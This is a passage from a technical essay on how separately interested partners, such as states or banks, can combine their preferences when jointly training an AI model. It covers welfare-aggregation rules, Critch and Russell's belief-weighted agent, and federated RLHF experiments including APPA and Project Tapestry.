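Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of dispute between separately trained agents in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. In a coin-collecting game, pairs that followed the same rule scored 0.82 or 0.95, on a scale where 0 means that cooperation failed. When one agent maximised the sum and the other also penalised inequality, the pair scored 0.12 in one arrangement of roles and 0.92 in the other. Letting one of the mismatched agents accept either rule raised the 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. Partners in joint training have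 an easier task because they can agree on a rule before the model exists, but each can also work out in advance which rule suits it.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for the weighted sum in 1955. It has four premises, here put in terms of partners:

1. Each partner ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility, meaning the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up.
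2. The group, or the model acting for it, also ranks prospects by expected utility.
3. If every partner is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group. If some partners prefer one prospect and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it too.
4. Everyone uses the same probabilities.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the partners' utilities, plus a constant that affects no decision, with positive weights.

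By the third premise, the group's utility can depend only on the partners' utilities. If a fair coin decides between policies A and B, each partner's expected utility is halfway between its utilities for A and B, and the group's is halfway between its own. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages, and only a weighted sum of the partners' utilities plus a constant satisfies this for all odds. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later writers repaired. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), the group's utility stays close to a weighted sum even under small violations of the third premise.

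The minimum rule conflicts with the second premise. It assigns 0 to both (10, 0) and (0, 10). But a fair coin toss between them gives each partner an expected 5, so the rule assigns 5 to the toss. Nobody who maximises expected utility can prefer a lottery to both of its prizes. Partners might reply that the toss is fairer, and that a group need not reason like a single person. That seems reasonable for burdens that partners could share either way, but it is less convincing if the toss decides whose law the model will break.

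Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open. In the example, the weighted sum is highest for X if Partner 1's weight is above 3/7, for Z if it is below 1/5, and for Y in between, so all three versions are compatible with the theorem. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights from a further axiom, but "equal" means little until the partners have agreed on units.

### Comparing one partner's scores with another's

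Expected utility has no natural unit or zero. *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains that a partner's utilities can all be multiplied by a positive number, or have a constant added to them, without changing the preferences they describe. For example, Partner 2 could report its scores on a scale ten times as long and still want exactly the same things.

| Rule | X (10, 20) | Y (6, 50) | Z (5.2, 52) | Choice |
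|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 30 | 56 | **57.2** | Z |
| Minimum | **10** | 6 | 5.2 | X |
| Nash product, fallback (0, 0) | 200 | **300** | 270.4 | Y |

The sum now picks Partner 2's favourite version, so Partner 2 gains by exaggerating. Under the minimum rule, exaggerating changes the choice from Partner 2's favourite to Partner 2's least favourite, because Partner 1 now has the lower score in every version and only Partner 1's scores affect the result. The Nash product is ten times larger for all three versions, so its choice stays the same.

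Differences in scale can arise without dishonesty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that annotators differ in how closely their choices follow the underlying reward, and Bradley-Terry training treats consistency as strength of preference. A response that annotators choose 99% of the time scores 4.6 points above the alternative, while one chosen 60% of the time scores 0.4 above it. A partner that trains its annotators on a clear manual could therefore count eleven times as much in a sum as one whose annotators work from a vague policy, even if both care equally. Asking for ratings instead of comparisons would not help much, because people use a 0–100 scale differently, and *PEBS* (2026) warns that pooling their ratings confuses those habits with real differences in preference.

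The zero point is also a problem, because Bradley-Terry training uses only differences between scores and so doesn't determine it. Adding 3 to all of Partner 2's original scores makes the minimum rule pick Y instead of Z. Multiplying the raw scores then gives 50 for X, 48 for Y and about 43 for Z, so X wins. Zhong and colleagues use such a product of raw scores and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. Subtracting a fallback score solves this, because that score also rises by 3. But someone then has to score the fallback with the same reward model, which means working out how each partner would fare without the agreement.

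A common remedy is to rescale each partner's scores so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. In the example, the sum, the minimum and the product then all pick Y. However, the rescaled scores depend on which options are included. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth version that Partner 1 scores at 6 and Partner 2, which finds it abhorrent, scores at −28. On Partner 2's new scale, X, Y and Z all lie between 0.9 and 1, so its preferences among them lose most of their influence on the sum. The sum now picks X, the worst of those three for Partner 2.

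### Fallbacks and bargaining power

The Nash rule is the only one with four properties that *S2T-RLHF* (2026) lists. It treats partners symmetrically, ignores the units of their scores, wastes no available gain and keeps its choice when rejected options disappear. (Strictly, these results assume that partners can also choose lotteries between policies. In the example, the product would then favour a lottery that picks X one time in twelve and Y otherwise.)

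However, the rule makes the result depend heavily on each partner's fallback. If Partner 1's fallback is 5, it gains only 1 point from Y and 0.2 from Z, so the Nash product is highest for X. Partner 2's result drops from 5 to 2, even though the versions of the model and both partners' values are the same and only how well Partner 1 would do by leaving has changed. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025), which uses the rule to combine parts of a neural network, points out that players may treat their fallbacks strategically, since a better one strengthens their position. In joint training, the strongest fallback usually belongs to whoever could build a frontier model alone.

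This power remains even under a rule that protects the worst-off partner. Stastny and colleagues define the egalitarian rule by each partner's gain over its fallback. With fallbacks of 5 and 0, the smallest gain is 2 under X, 1 under Y and 0.2 under Z, so this version of the minimum rule also picks X. Chakraborty and colleagues compare raw scores, which would still favour Z. But if Partner 1's fallback rose to 5.5, it would do worse under Z than with no agreement, and would have good reason to leave.

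The Nash rule can also, oddly, leave a partner worse off when an option it dislikes becomes slightly better for it. If the fallbacks are again zero and Partner 1 improves X so that Partner 2 gets 3.1 from it instead of 2, the product for X rises to 31. That beats the 30 for Y, so Partner 2 ends up with 3.1 instead of 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule avoids this result. It measures each partner's gain as a fraction of the most that partner could get and favours equal fractions, so Y still wins, although narrowly.

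Attitudes to risk also affect the result. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) considers two agents dividing a pie. One values a share $x$ at $x$, and the other, risk-averse agent values its share $1-x$ at $\sqrt{1-x}$. The Nash product $x\sqrt{1-x}$ is highest at $x = 2/3$, so the risk-averse agent gets a third. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives it about 38%. In a bargaining model where the two sides take turns making offers, the side less harmed by delay gets more. Both effects could hurt a state that answers to a strict court or needs a working model before a deployment. Such a state might accept poor terms because it fears the alternative, and the Nash rule would build those terms into the trained model.

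This makes the Nash rule a better guide to what partners are likely to agree on than to what they ought to. That is still useful, because a fairer arrangement produces no shared model if the strongest partner rejects it.

### Prohibitions and finite weights

All of these rules treat a partner's norms as part of its score, so gains elsewhere can outweigh a prohibition. Suppose Partner 1's law forbids a certain response, and its reward model therefore scores that response 100 points below a refusal. With equal weights, the sum still prefers the forbidden response if Partner 2 gains more than 100 points from it. That may never happen on a single request. But a policy that breaks the law once in 1,000 requests lowers Partner 1's score by an average of only 0.1 points per request. If the same policy makes ordinary answers 0.2 points better for either partner, the sum prefers it to a policy that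 never breaks the law. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points means that larger gains are needed to offset each breach, but the sum can still prefer a policy that breaks the law.

The minimum rule and the Nash product don't prevent this when they use average scores. Partner 1's average combines the breach with better answers on ordinary requests, so Partner 1 can appear to have benefited from a policy that resulted in a court case against it.

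A hard constraint removes the price. Let $S(x)$ again be the set of responses to request $x$ that every partner permits. The partners choose the policy that maximises

$$\sum_i w_i V_i(\pi) \quad \text{subject to every response to } x \text{ lying in } S(x).$$

If version X of the model gives responses that Partner 2's law forbids, the partners exclude it before comparing any scores. Y then has a higher sum than Z, 11 to 10.4. X stays excluded however much Partner 1 would gain from it, and rescaling the scores doesn't change which versions are excluded.

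In one of Park and colleagues' methods, an absolute penalty has a very different effect from a heavy one. Each annotator states how probable each response should be, instead of comparing responses. For two partners, one of their formulas multiplies the partners' probabilities for each response, takes the square root and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose Partner 1 gives an answer 90% and a refusal 10%, while Partner 2 gives the answer 0.1% and the refusal 99.9%. The combined model would answer about 9% of the time. If Partner 2 lowers its 0.1% to zero, the combined model never answers. If Partner 1 also gives the refusal zero, the formula fails because every result is zero and they can't be rescaled to add up to 1, just as an intersection of permitted sets can be empty.

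Multiplication is a similar way to build a veto into the reward. *GTAlign* (2025) combines the user's welfare with the model's own by taking the square root of their product, and it requires the total to be zero whenever either is zero. Two partners could copy this by giving every breach a score equal to the fallback. This would work reasonably well if they multiplied the scores for each response separately. If they multiplied averages over many requests instead, good responses would again make up for the breach.

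Hard constraints let a partner gain a lot of power by declaring something unlawful. If Partner 2 claimed that its law forbids both X and Y, only Z, the option Partner 2 likes best, would remain. The other partners would be right to ask to see the statute. Training also can't guarantee that a model will always stay within the permitted set, so a rule that must hold every time needs a filter or a human check outside the weights.

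Not every legal norm should be a hard constraint. The law of war prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Applying that rule already requires a judgement about trade-offs, which a reward model can represent. Absolute norms are harder to represent because they conflict with Harsanyi's first premise. A partner might prefer a useful answer to a refusal, and a refusal to an unlawful answer. If it maximises expected utility, it must accept some sufficiently small chance of the unlawful answer in return for a near-certain useful one. A partner with an absolute prohibition would accept no such chance, however small, so no finite score can represent its preferences correctly.

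### An agent for partners with different beliefs

Harsanyi's fourth premise is that everyone uses the same probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017) drop this premise in *Servant of Many Masters*. They consider an agent that companies or states build together even though they disagree about both how the world works and what they want.

The partners choose the agent's policy in advance. It may start by choosing at random between several complete plans, so any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. The achievable pairs of expected utilities therefore form a convex shape, meaning one with no dents. Each Pareto-optimal policy lies on its outer edge and maximises, for some weights $w_1$ and $w_2$,

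$$w_1 E_1[U_1] + w_2 E_2[U_2].$$

Here $U_i$ is partner $i$'s utility, and $E_i$ is an average taken with partner $i$'s own beliefs.

Suppose the agent makes one observation $o$ and then acts. Partner $i$ gave that observation a probability of $P_i(o)$ beforehand. Splitting both averages by observation gives

$$\sum_o \Big( w_1 P_1(o)\, E_1[U_1 \mid o, \pi(o)] + w_2 P_2(o)\, E_2[U_2 \mid o, \pi(o)] \Big).$$

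The policy can specify a different action for each observation, so the best policy maximises each bracket separately. Once the agent has seen $o$, it should therefore act as though partner $i$'s weight were

$$w_i P_i(o),$$

the original weight multiplied by the probability that the partner's beliefs gave to what the agent saw. After several observations, the multiplier is the probability of the whole sequence, given the agent's actions so far. If the partners share the same beliefs, their multipliers are always equal and Harsanyi's fixed weights return.

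The calculation is the same as Bayes' rule, the standard way to update beliefs on evidence, but it also gives the partner that predicts better more control over what the agent tries to achieve.

Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake. Alice and Bob have a robot that will either give one of them the whole cake or give each of them half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

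Both weights start at ½. If the cake turns out to be red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, cutting it in half is worth 10, and giving it to Bob is worth 1.5. So Alice gets the cake if it is red and, by the same reasoning, Bob gets it if it is green. Beforehand, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from an even split. No fixed pair of weights can achieve this, because the robot would then divide red and green cakes the same way, except when breaking ties.

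In effect, the robot settles a bet between the partners. Both gladly accept it because each expects to win, but they can't both be right. If red and green are equally likely, each partner should expect 15, which is less than the 20 from an even split. The total is also 30 instead of 40, whatever the colour. The policy is Pareto-optimal only by the beliefs the partners hold when they sign.

Partners who suspect they are both overconfident could merge their beliefs first. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) discusses rules that build a group's beliefs from weighted averages of its members' beliefs. Averaging Alice's and Bob's beliefs makes the two colours equally likely, and with equal weights the robot then cuts the cake in half.

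Influence can shift quickly. Suppose one partner assigned 60% probability to each thing the agent observed and the other assigned 50%. After 20 observations, the better forecaster's weight has grown 38-fold relative to the other's. If the two weights started equal, the better forecaster now has about 97% of the total.

### Whether partners could keep such a bargain

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind and tested it on a simulated frozen lake. The two partners wanted it to reach different goals. Partner 1 believed that every move would work as intended, while Partner 2 believed that moves would fail 20% of the time.

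In the first run, every move worked. The agent initially headed for Partner 2's goal. Each success multiplied Partner 2's weight by 0.8 and left Partner 1's unchanged, so after eight successes the ratio of Partner 1's weight to Partner 2's had grown about sixfold. The agent then turned towards Partner 1's goal. In the second run, moves could fail, and the first one did. Partner 1's beliefs had given failure a probability of zero, so Partner 1's weight dropped to zero, and no later observation could restore it.

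Desai and colleagues also simulated what the losing partner would expect from then on. Partner 2's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Partner 1's collapsed as soon as the first move failed. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the losing partner might be tempted to stop cooperating, but the theorem assumes that it stays. States can leave agreements, and anyone who holds the weights of a jointly trained model can retrain it. Something would have to keep the partners in the bargain, such as shared control of the computers that run the model, or continuing benefits that the loser would forfeit by leaving.

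The theorem also assumes that the partners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is stricter than it looks, because if Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should treat his opinion as evidence and revise her own. Allies often disagree because their intelligence services have seen different evidence and won't share it. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests that one party might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information. For a factual dispute, such as whether a truck belongs to a militia, sharing the evidence is almost certainly better than betting on who is right.

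Reviewers of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* raised two more practical doubts. Partners may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough for the calculation, and people often choose a fair arrangement over a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. The lake test is also very small, with two invented partners who only want the agent to reach a particular square.

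Pareto-optimality alone doesn't protect a partner either. Critch observes that a policy serving only one party is Pareto-optimal, and that his result takes no account of what each party could get by walking away. The partners still have to bargain over the starting weights, and a partner might exaggerate its fallback to get a larger one. (Park and colleagues propose payments that would make honest reports worthwhile, though for annotators' preferences and not for fallbacks.)

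For partners with binding norms, the most serious problem is that the theorem treats a legal duty as just another preference. Suppose two allies share a surveillance drone, and one keeps misjudging where hostile vehicles will appear. The drone gives that ally's interests less weight after each wrong forecast, so if the ally's law is represented only in its utility function, the drone gradually stops obeying that law. But a state's laws bind it just as much when its forecasts are poor. Critch and Russell cite planning methods that rank objectives and use a lower one only to break ties between options that do equally well on a higher one, but these methods don't address partners with different beliefs. The allies could instead exclude every action that either country's law forbids, and use the shifting weights only for choices among the remaining actions, such as which valley the drone searches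 first.

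## Experiments in which partners train together and keep their data apart

Every rule for weighing partners' interests requires scores, and the scores come from data that partners often can't share. A bank may not be allowed to send customer records abroad, and an air force is unlikely to put its target images on an ally's server. Federated training avoids this problem because partners send a coordinator only the weights of a model they have trained themselves or their scores for responses the coordinator has generated.

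In most of the experiments below, the partners are countries in opinion surveys. The exception is Project Tapestry, whose first results, from September 2026, come from institutions in India, Australia and the United States.

### Merging weights

The coordinator starts by sending every partner a copy of the same model. Each partner trains its copy on its own data and sends back the new weights. The coordinator averages these, one number at a time, and sends out the averaged model for the next round. If $\theta_i^t$ stands for partner $i$'s weights after its training in round $t$, the next shared model is

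$$\theta^{t+1} = \sum_i p_i\, \theta_i^t,$$

where the shares $p_i$ add up to 1. The standard method, federated averaging, sets $p_i$ to partner $i$'s share of all the training examples.

With those shares, partners keep their data private but have the same influence as if they had pooled it. Suppose Partner A has 7,000 examples, Partner B has 3,000, and each tries to lower the average loss on its own examples. Multiplying A's average by 0.7 and B's by 0.3 and adding the two gives the average loss over all 10,000 examples, which is what they would try to lower if they pooled their data. Partners who want equal influence have to tell the coordinator to use equal shares, which it can do without seeing any data.

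Averaging two models' weights also doesn't average their behaviour. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two numbers in turn. A's copy has the numbers 2 and 0.5, and B's has 0.5 and 2, so both return the input unchanged. The averaged network has 1.25 and 1.25, so it returns about 1.56 times the input. Merging works in practice because all copies start each round from the same weights and train too briefly for those weights to diverge much. If two partners trained on contradictory rules for a long time between merges, the merged model might keep neither rule.

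In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) used this method to train a preference predictor, a small network that takes some of a group's survey answers and predicts how the group's members would divide on other questions. It can also serve as a reward model. Using data from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, they trained the predictor on 60% of the groups, tested it on the other 40%, and compared it with a predictor trained centrally.

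The federated predictor had nearly reached its final loss after 634 rounds, while the central one took 1,180 epochs (passes over the groups). Srewa and colleagues describe this as 46% faster convergence. However, each round included six epochs of local training, so each group had trained for about 3,800 local epochs by then. Federated training therefore reduced the number of exchanges but not the amount of computation. On groups it had never seen, the federated predictor scored about 4% better than the central one, and its accuracy was about as even across groups. These are averages over four runs, so they are fairly good evidence that keeping data apart reduces accuracy little, if at all, at least for a small network that predicts survey answers.

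### Sharing scores

Alternatively, the coordinator can hold the only copy of the language model and do all the training. It generates responses to a batch of prompts and sends them to the partners. Each partner scores the responses with its own reward model and returns the scores. The coordinator combines the scores using the partners' chosen aggregation rule, uses the result as the reward for one step of RLHF, and generates the next batch. This form of federated RLHF suits partners with little computing power, since scoring a response takes far less computation than training a language model.

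It also gives the coordinator a lot of control. The coordinator chooses the starting model, the prompts and the strength of the KL penalty, and a strong penalty can outweigh any scores the partners return. The coordinator may also learn a good deal about the partners' norms, because it sees how each partner scored each response. A partner that gives a near-zero score to every response about a certain weapon has more or less disclosed its caveat, even without sharing its manual. Merging weights carries a similar risk, since outsiders can sometimes infer sensitive information from a model's parameters, as Srewa and colleagues acknowledge.

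In two later experiments by the same researchers, groups share scores in this way. Both experiments combine the two designs by using PluralLLM as every group's reward model. The groups first train one predictor by merging weights, and then each group gives the predictor examples of its own answers to get its own scores. The coordinator never receives the raw survey data.

### The fairness index

To compare aggregation rules, these experiments report a fairness index along with the scores. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the partners' scores for a response and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The index for that response is

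$$F = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma/\mu)^2},$$

and the published figure is the average over all questions. If every partner gives the same score, $\sigma$ is zero and the index is 1.

The index measures only equality, so a model that serves all partners equally badly scores higher than one that serves them all well but unevenly. Two partners who each score a response at 0.2 produce a perfect 1. If they score it at 0.9 and 0.6, the mean is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.15, and the index falls to about 0.96, although both partners are much better off.

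The index can also stay high when one partner in a large group is neglected. If 19 partners score a response at 0.8 and the twentieth scores it at 0.5, the index is 0.993. For a partner whose law the model is breaking, the score of the worst-served partner is much more informative than the index. Even that score is usually an average over many questions.

### Four rules compared

In December 2025, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki published *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They tuned Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew surveys, treating each country as a partner. One question was about Germany's influence in the European Union, and the possible answers were too much, too little, about right, and don't know.

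In one task the model ranked four answers by how popular they would be. A country's reward depended on how well this ranking matched its own. A correct first place earned 4 points, a correct second place 3, then 2 and 1, and the total was divided by 10. The researchers call this a Borda score, but it is not the Borda voting rule. If a country's order is A, B, C, D and the model answers A, C, B, D, it gets first and last place right and scores 0.5. Random guessing would average 0.25.

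The researchers tried four ways of combining the countries' rewards: the average, the minimum, the maximum, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far. The table also includes the model after supervised tuning on preferences averaged over the whole population, before any RLHF.

| Rule | Average country | Worst-served country | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
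| Supervised tuning only | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.58 | **0.47** | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | **0.61** | 0.45 | **0.95** |

The adaptive rule produced the best average and the most equal scores, but the worst-off country scored slightly higher under plain averaging. Srewa and colleagues credit the adaptive rule with the highest worst-group score, about 0.61, but in their table that number is the average over all countries.

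Surprisingly, the minimum rule, which is meant to protect the worst-served country, also gave that country its lowest score under any of the four rules. One likely reason is that the rule takes the minimum separately for each response. The worst-served country may differ from question to question, so the model keeps changing direction and no single country benefits much. The maximum rule, which should be the least fair, did as well for the worst-served country as the adaptive rule. When the researchers used Kendall's tau, a different measure of agreement between rankings, as the reward, the maximum rule did best in all three columns of the table.

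The differences between the rules are small, and the comparison gives no margins of error, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. They may also mean the countries didn't disagree much, in which case an answer that pleases the most satisfied country pleases most of the others. The researchers say the Pew data may be relatively easy to reconcile, and recommend tests on preferences that conflict more.

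### How APPA adjusts the weights

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) developed the adaptive rule further in *APPA*, short for Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment. The coordinator keeps a running record $h_i$ of how well the model has served each partner. After each round it mixes 80% of the old record with 20% of the partner's latest average reward, so one bad round has little effect. It then sets the partner's weight to

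$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{(1-h_i)/0.1}}{\sum_j e^{(1-h_j)/0.1}}.$$

The weights add up to 1, and they respond strongly to small gaps. If two partners have records of 0.6 and 0.5, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. If the records are 0.8 and 0.5, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95. The combined reward for a response with individual rewards $r_i$ is

$$R = \ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\alpha_i r_i}\Big),$$

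a variation on Park and colleagues' family of rules with a changing weight for each partner. Once the fairness index for a batch reaches 0.99, the coordinator uses a plain average instead.

This formula protects a partner over time, but not on every response. Suppose two partners have identical records, so each has a weight of ½. A compromise that both score at 0.5 gets a combined reward of 0.25, while a response that one partner scores at 1 and the other at 0 gets 0.28. If a score of 0 means a breach of law, training favours the breach over a lawful compromise. Repeated breaches would lower the second partner's record and raise its weight, which would eventually correct the model, but only after the breaches had happened.

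The 0.99 threshold also has a weakness. If most responses looked like the earlier example, with 19 partners at 0.8 and one at 0.5, the scores would count as equal enough for the coordinator to return to plain averaging, even though the twentieth partner still needed the extra weight. The December comparison used an even looser threshold of 0.9, which two partners with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 would meet.

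Like the sum and the minimum, APPA needs partners' scores to be comparable. They are comparable in the experiments because one formula calculates every group's reward. But a real partner whose own reward model scored answers harshly would look badly served and so gain influence.

### Where APPA won and where it lost

The tests covered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. They used two collections of survey questions. In GlobalQA, which contains the Pew questions, the partners are countries. In OQA, which contains questions from American surveys, the partners are groups defined by factors such as religion, income, education, region and party.

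The ranking task produced the largest gains. Each cell below lists the average group's score first and the worst-served group's score second.

| Survey and model | Untuned | Averaging | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, Gemma | 0.461 / 0.434 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | **0.511 / 0.461** |
| GlobalQA, Llama | 0.363 / 0.351 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | **0.536 / 0.487** |
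| GlobalQA, Qwen | 0.326 / 0.277 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | **0.442 / 0.429** |
| OQA, Gemma | 0.383 / 0.255 | **0.518** / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / **0.315** |
| OQA, Llama | 0.364 / 0.231 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / **0.294** | **0.499** / 0.285 |
| OQA, Qwen | 0.334 / 0.218 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / **0.237** | **0.450** / 0.230 |

Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over averaging. That figure comes from the top row, where the score was 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with APPA. The difference reflects averaging's poor result there as much as APPA's performance, because the untuned model already scored at least 0.434 for every country. APPA's gain over the untuned model was 6%.

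The low 0.359 was due partly to averaging and partly to the supervised tuning that came before RLHF. That tuning used the most common answer to each question and had already lowered Gemma's worst score to 0.329. With Llama, averaging itself lowered the worst-served country's score, from 0.450 after supervised tuning to 0.417 after RLHF with averaged rewards.

The top row also shows why a partner should insist on a comparison with its fallback. Every country scored at least 0.434 before tuning, so under either averaging or the minimum rule, at least one would have been better off with the original model.

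APPA's advantage was much smaller on the American surveys, where it raised the worst-served group's score by 2% to 10% over averaging. The minimum rule scored higher than APPA for that group with Llama and Qwen, and averaging had a higher mean score than APPA with Gemma. With Gemma and Qwen, supervised tuning alone had already given the worst-served group a slightly higher score (0.318 and 0.239) than APPA did.

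In the other task, the model gave each answer a probability, such as 0.65, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, and scored higher the closer these were to the shares of people who would choose each answer. On GlobalQA, with all three models, APPA had the highest average score and the highest score for the worst-served country. Its score for the worst-served country beat that of averaging by about 4% with Gemma and Llama and 15% with Qwen.

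OQA needed a different measure of closeness, because most of its answers run along a scale such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". With $K$ answers, the reward was

$$r = 1 - \frac{W}{K-1},$$

where $W$ is the average number of steps by which probability has to move to turn the model's forecast into the group's. On a question with four answers, being one step off scores 0.67 and being at the wrong end of the scale scores 0. APPA again did best with Gemma and Llama, but with Qwen the minimum rule's average was clearly higher, at 0.823 against 0.780. Srewa and colleagues suggest that the model was too small to respond to the adaptive weights.

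### What survey countries leave out

These experiments show that a coordinator can tune a model on partners' scores without seeing their data, and that the choice of aggregation rule can affect the results. Findings about particular rules are less likely to hold for partners with binding norms.

Part of the problem is that the experiments use predictions as the correct answers. Most countries had answered only some of the questions, so PluralLLM filled the gaps. A high score means that the language model's output matches PluralLLM's predictions, which is at best indirect evidence that the country's people would approve of that output.

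The task matters more, because the model only makes forecasts and doesn't give advice or take any action. Its prompt asks what "a typical group" would choose without naming a country, so the model has to find one forecast that suits everybody reasonably well. Such a forecast always exists. If 80% of one country's respondents and 20% of another's choose an answer, a forecast of 50% is 30 points away from both, which is imperfect but doesn't wrong either country. Bank A and Bank B have no such midpoint when one law forbids a report and the other requires it.

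The experiments also use models of at most three billion parameters. Srewa and colleagues propose testing long answers, computer code and creative writing next, and note that designing the reward for these is an open problem. A legal norm raises the same difficulty, because somebody has to turn it into a score between 0 and 1.

### Project Tapestry

The partners in Project Tapestry are real institutions rather than survey countries. AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched it in April 2026 with the computer scientist Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. According to AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), the aim is an open frontier model that institutions and countries train together while keeping control of their data.

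Its design has a shared base model at the centre and a "node" for each partner. A partner can privately contribute its less sensitive data to a central training collection. It keeps the rest at its own node, trains on it locally and sends only the weights. In return, the partner receives the improved base model and the right to build and own a derivative model.

This arrangement could keep some conflicts between norms out of the shared model, because AI Alliance's plan lets each partner align its own derivative with its priorities. According to the project's technical website, a working group on "sovereign alignment" is developing the steps for turning the base into a model that reflects local values and institutions. Allied forces similarly agree on a common plan and let each state add its own caveats.

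The base won't be free of norms, though, because a partner that trains on its own court rulings or newspapers and sends back the weights contributes some of the norms in those texts along with their vocabulary. The project also invites preference data, which carry norms more directly. Partners will still have to agree on what goes into the base, and a separate group is working out how to make such decisions and how to prevent any one participant from taking control of the project.

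The binding rules that Tapestry's design deals with govern where partners' data may go. In AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*, Dean Wampler of IBM described nodes that train on data that legally can't leave the country. He named three difficulties: different hardware, the complexity of merging, and preventing the model from memorising private data. AI Alliance's account of its results includes no test in which one partner's law required the model to give a response that another's forbade, and Srewa and colleagues didn't test this in their experiments either.

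### The first results from three countries

The project's first stage, Milestone Zero, ended on 1 September 2026, and AI Alliance published a report, *Our First Milestone for Project Tapestry*, nine days later. The participants included BharatGen, an Indian AI company, and Monash University in Australia, and there were two more sites in Sydney and Virginia. In two trials, the four sites trained and tuned shared models by exchanging weights, without moving any training data.

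When the sites merged their weights half as often, with the total amount of training held constant, the result was about a third worse. This is to be expected, since copies that train alone for longer have more time to diverge. AI Alliance's project page doesn't specify which measure became worse or how large the models were, so the result suggests that merge frequency matters, but the figure is of limited use for planning.

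The Indian site also had more graphics processors and network capacity than the Australian site, so it finished training on its data first, after merging only a couple of updates from Australia. AI Alliance concludes that differences in hardware determine how much the sites learn from each other.

This matters for partners who have agreed to count equally in every merge. If one finishes training before most of the other's updates arrive, its copy will mostly reflect its own data. The faster site could wait, but Tapestry limits the wait so that no partner can hold up the rest. When one site lost its connection, its peer continued training on the latest available update. This is a sensible way to keep a long run going, but it means that a partner with poor hardware or an unreliable connection loses influence without anyone having decided that it should.

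### When tuning changed the answers but not the behaviour

The most troubling result for Tapestry's design, reported by AI Alliance, is that further pretraining on a culture's texts changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. A partner that tuned its derivative this way could therefore end up with a model that answers questionnaires as its country would but otherwise behaves like the shared base. Baines and colleagues found a similar gap with their fictional Charter. If the result holds up, partners will need more than local texts to add their own norms afterwards. Worked examples or preference data might do better, since they train behaviour directly.

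*Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot* (jneums, 2026), a public contribution to the project's code, describes such a test in more detail. It is probably the test behind AI Alliance's finding, although the project page doesn't name its source. jneums used continued pretraining (CPT) to train versions of Qwen3-4B on Arabic Wikipedia. One version's articles covered law, religion, family and ethics. Another's covered subjects such as weather, sport and mathematics, in about the same amount of Arabic. A values survey in Arabic then measured how far each version had moved towards Egypt's position on a well-known map of cultural values. If both moved equally, the cause would be the Arabic language and not the articles' cultural content.

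The results changed a lot from run to run. In the fifth run, the culturally grounded version ended up closer to Egypt than the neutral one by 0.080, more than seven times the standard deviation between repeats. In the sixth, with freshly collected articles, the difference was −0.008. The repeats in the fifth run had all used the same articles, so they couldn't reveal how much depended on which articles were in the collection. (For scale, the map places Egypt at −0.34 on one axis and −0.89 on the other, so even the larger effect was small.)

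jneums then repeated the experiment on four different selections of articles. With the version of Qwen that had not yet been tuned for chat, the difference averaged 0.051, three times its standard deviation. With the chat version it disappeared. The plan written before the experiment also required the grounded version to move at least 0.05 towards Egypt in absolute terms. It moved 0.039, so the experiment failed its own test, though narrowly.

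In the behaviour test, the model wrote what it would do in everyday situations, and a second model judged which of several courses of action each reply was closest to. None of the versions changed its behaviour in the fifth run. But in a later run, which used the model before it was tuned for chat, behaviour moved 0.067 towards Egypt. The safest reading of AI Alliance's finding is therefore that nobody has yet shown a reliable change in behaviour from this kind of training, which doesn't rule out that a change occurs.

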